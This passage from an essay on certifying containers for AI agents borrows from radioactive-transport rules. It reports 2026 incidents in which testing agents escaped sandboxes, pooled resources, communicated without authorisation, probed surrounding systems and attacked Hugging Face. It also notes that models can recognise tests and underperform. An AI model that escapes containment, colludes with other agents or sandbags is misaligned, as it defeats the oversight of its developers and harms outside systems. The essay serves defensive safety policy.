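The biggest gap is the lack of a **unit of hazard** for AI. The EU counts training operations, which are a poor measure of harm. Since the breach, OpenAI has required reasoning monitors for all tool-using training and evaluation of models with "GPT‑5.6 Sol capability or higher", which makes one model the measure for others. Scientists once defined the curie, the older unit of radioactivity, by comparison with a gram of radium, but they could also measure fractions of a curie. Nobody knows how to define a fraction of GPT‑5.6 Sol's capability.

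A model's hazard also depends on its task. OpenAI found that the agents behind the breach were mostly working with extremely high reasoning effort. Of the tasks they discussed with each other, 93% came from a group of 198 that none of the company's models had solved. The same model might have stayed within bounds on easier tasks, whereas the activity of a caesium source does not depend on how it is transported.

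AI hazards don't add up the way fractions of A2 do. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work alone, but they pooled discoveries and computing power and achieved more than any one of them could have. Fissile material is a better comparison than ordinary radioactivity, because the rules limit how many packages of it may travel together. A tier would need a similar limit on how many copies of a model run at once, and a test of whether they can communicate.

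An accident scenario would be easier to agree on. A committee could specify a container with one undetected open route, a task with no permitted solution, and twenty copies of a model that can cooperate if they find a way. These choices would be somewhat arbitrary, but so was the 9 m drop. The resulting harm would be harder to specify, because the IAEA's scenario ends in a dose in sieverts, while the AI version ends when a model reaches an outside computer, which could lead to nothing or to harmful software on 15 machines.

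Test results would depend heavily on the attacker. Unlike with a drop test, two laboratories could get very different results from the same sandbox if one used Mythos 5 and the other an older model. Agreeing on one fixed attacking model would make the results repeatable, apart from some random variation, but they would soon be out of date. If the test were published, developers could patch exactly the weaknesses it covers, but outsiders couldn't check a secret test.

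AI containment is easier to test against a numerical pass mark than a spent-fuel cask is, because a laboratory can run a sandbox tens of thousands of times. Anthropic had six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. To show with 95% confidence that a container fails less often than that, testers would need about 70,000 runs without a failure.

But those runs would have to be independent, and often they are not. Four of Anthropic's six came from the same scenario. AISI found agents using accounts and other material that earlier agents had left behind. Repeating one scenario 70,000 times would provide little evidence about a scenario nobody had thought of.

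**The default for unknown contents** is reversed in AI testing. In transport, the less is known about a load, the lower its limit. Developers run capability tests because they don't yet know what a model can do, and they switch off some of its safeguards because filters would hide the abilities they are trying to measure. The least understood models therefore ran with less protection than the public versions have. The surrounding container then has to be stronger than usual, but in 2026 it was often weaker. Anthropic now says that test environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system its models run in.

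Exceptions are easier to allow than to compensate for. Special arrangement requires a shipper to compensate for any rule it breaks. AISI removed two protections, the developers' filters and the barrier to the internet, without adding monitoring designed for the exercise. Its staff had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and, by AISI's own account, did not revisit the decision quickly enough as the models' abilities grew. AISI now requires an active justification for internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. This is much closer to special arrangement.

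### Arguments for and against

The best argument for advance certification is that the container would be ready before the model. After the July breach, OpenAI's largest planned training run waited while the company had to strengthen its safeguards, which it said brought significant cost and delays to research. A tested container would have let at least some of that work continue. It would also take pressure off the judgement about each model, because when a company has a nearly finished model and no adequate container, everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the model is less dangerous than it looks.

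A common standard would also help developers who use the same evaluators. Irregular and its customers had different understandings of how the tests should run, and a written specification would have given both sides something to check against. Irregular has said it will publish a paper on good practice for containment, which could become a first draft of that standard.

However, a shared container also spreads its faults. One evaluator's mistake affected models from four developers, and none of them noticed for months. But a single repair fixed it for all four, and Irregular says it has resolved all the known issues. On balance, this favours a common standard, provided that someone other than the supplier inspects the container.

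Set-up errors are a more serious objection. A certificate covers a design, but the faults at Irregular were in how people had configured the system on the day. Transport has the same problem, as the iridium shipment from Sweden showed. Transport rules require checks before every shipment, and an AI tier could require staff to try every route to the internet before loading a model. Anthropic lists this among the measures that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely.

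Sceptics can also point to models that recognise tests and hold back, but this is a bigger problem for certifying models than for certifying containers. When certifying a container, testers can tell a model to break out, so they learn what it can do without having to guess what it would choose to do. A model that deliberately underperformed would still make the container look stronger than it is, which is a reason to have human experts attack the container too.

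Frequent security patches are also a problem, because a Type B certificate covers one fixed design. A software container that nobody may change without a new certificate would become less safe over time. Automated retesting after each patch could solve most of this problem. OpenAI is already investing in using its own models to test isolation continuously.

### One illustrative tier

Suppose a regulator wanted a containment tier for running AI agents on tasks that need no internet access. The numbers below are invented, and a real committee would debate each of them.

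- **Contents limit:** With its safeguards off and plenty of computing time, the model solves at most half as many of 200 secret break-in tasks as the strongest model available to the testers. No more than 20 copies run at once.
- **Test:** Engineers disable one layer of protection at random, to imitate a set-up error. Twenty copies of the strongest available model, without safeguards, then have 24 hours to reach a decoy computer outside. The engineers repeat this 3,000 times, and human experts make their own attempts.
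- **Pass mark:** Nothing reaches the decoy, and staff get an alarm within 30 minutes whenever a copy gets past any layer.
- **Check before use:** Staff confirm that every route to the internet is closed.
- **Expiry:** The certificate lasts six months. It ends sooner if a stronger model appears or if someone finds a serious flaw in a component.

Attacking an already damaged container follows the logic of the Type B test sequence. The limit of half the attacker's score provides a safety margin, but it has no better basis than the old factor of 10,000 for plutonium capsules.

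This tier would probably have prevented the incidents at Irregular, because the route to the internet was open from the start and the check before use should have found it. AISI's exercise would not have qualified because it needed internet access, so AISI would have had to apply for an exception. The tier would have prevented the Hugging Face breach only if the testers had found the unknown flaws first, and OpenAI's own tests had not found them.

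Even if all 3,000 attempts fail, the testers can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. Such a test would have an 88% chance of missing a fault that shows up once in 23,500 runs, the average rate in Anthropic's review. Adding random set-up errors to the test helps catch only the kinds of error that engineers think to imitate.

The contents limit is also a problem because a model that solves half as many tasks is not necessarily half as dangerous. A model could fail most of the 200 tasks and still be good at the one kind of attack that works against this container. The score also depends on how much computing time the testers allow, so a developer who later gave the model ten times as much could push its score over the limit without changing the model.

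A consignor can measure a source's activity without letting any of it out, but testers can only score a model's ability to break into systems by running it with tools. The container for that test would have to be safe for a model of unknown ability. One answer is to test at short intervals during training, so that each version is only slightly more able than the last. OpenAI's records offer some support for this, since unauthorised communication between agents and attempts to probe the surrounding systems both became more frequent over the course of a training run, and monitoring those rates would have given a warning.

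The expiry date would not have helped much in 2026. A six-month certificate issued on 1 April would have been valid until the end of September. OpenAI began training the research models in May and June, and one of them drove the attack on Hugging Face in July. Ending the certificate when a stronger model appears is a better rule, but someone would have to recognise the stronger model in time, and every developer's certificate would end at the same time.

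The tier fails for the newest models. Its test uses the strongest available model as the attacker, and a new frontier model will often be stronger than that, so it would nearly always exceed the limit. Raising the limit to the attacker's full score would remove the safety margin and still exclude the models that people most want to contain. The tier would suit models a step or two behind the frontier, under a generic limit and without a separate argument for each one, much as a Type A package suits modest amounts of caesium.

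A frontier model would need approval by name for a particular container and job, like the contents of a Type B package. Human experts could stand in for the stronger attacker that doesn't exist yet, though they work slowly and can make only a limited number of attempts. Moon and Varshney's kind of proof doesn't require an attacker, but it works best when an agent can do very little. Agents must be able to do much more than that in tests of hacking ability, where all the 2026 incidents in the table happened.
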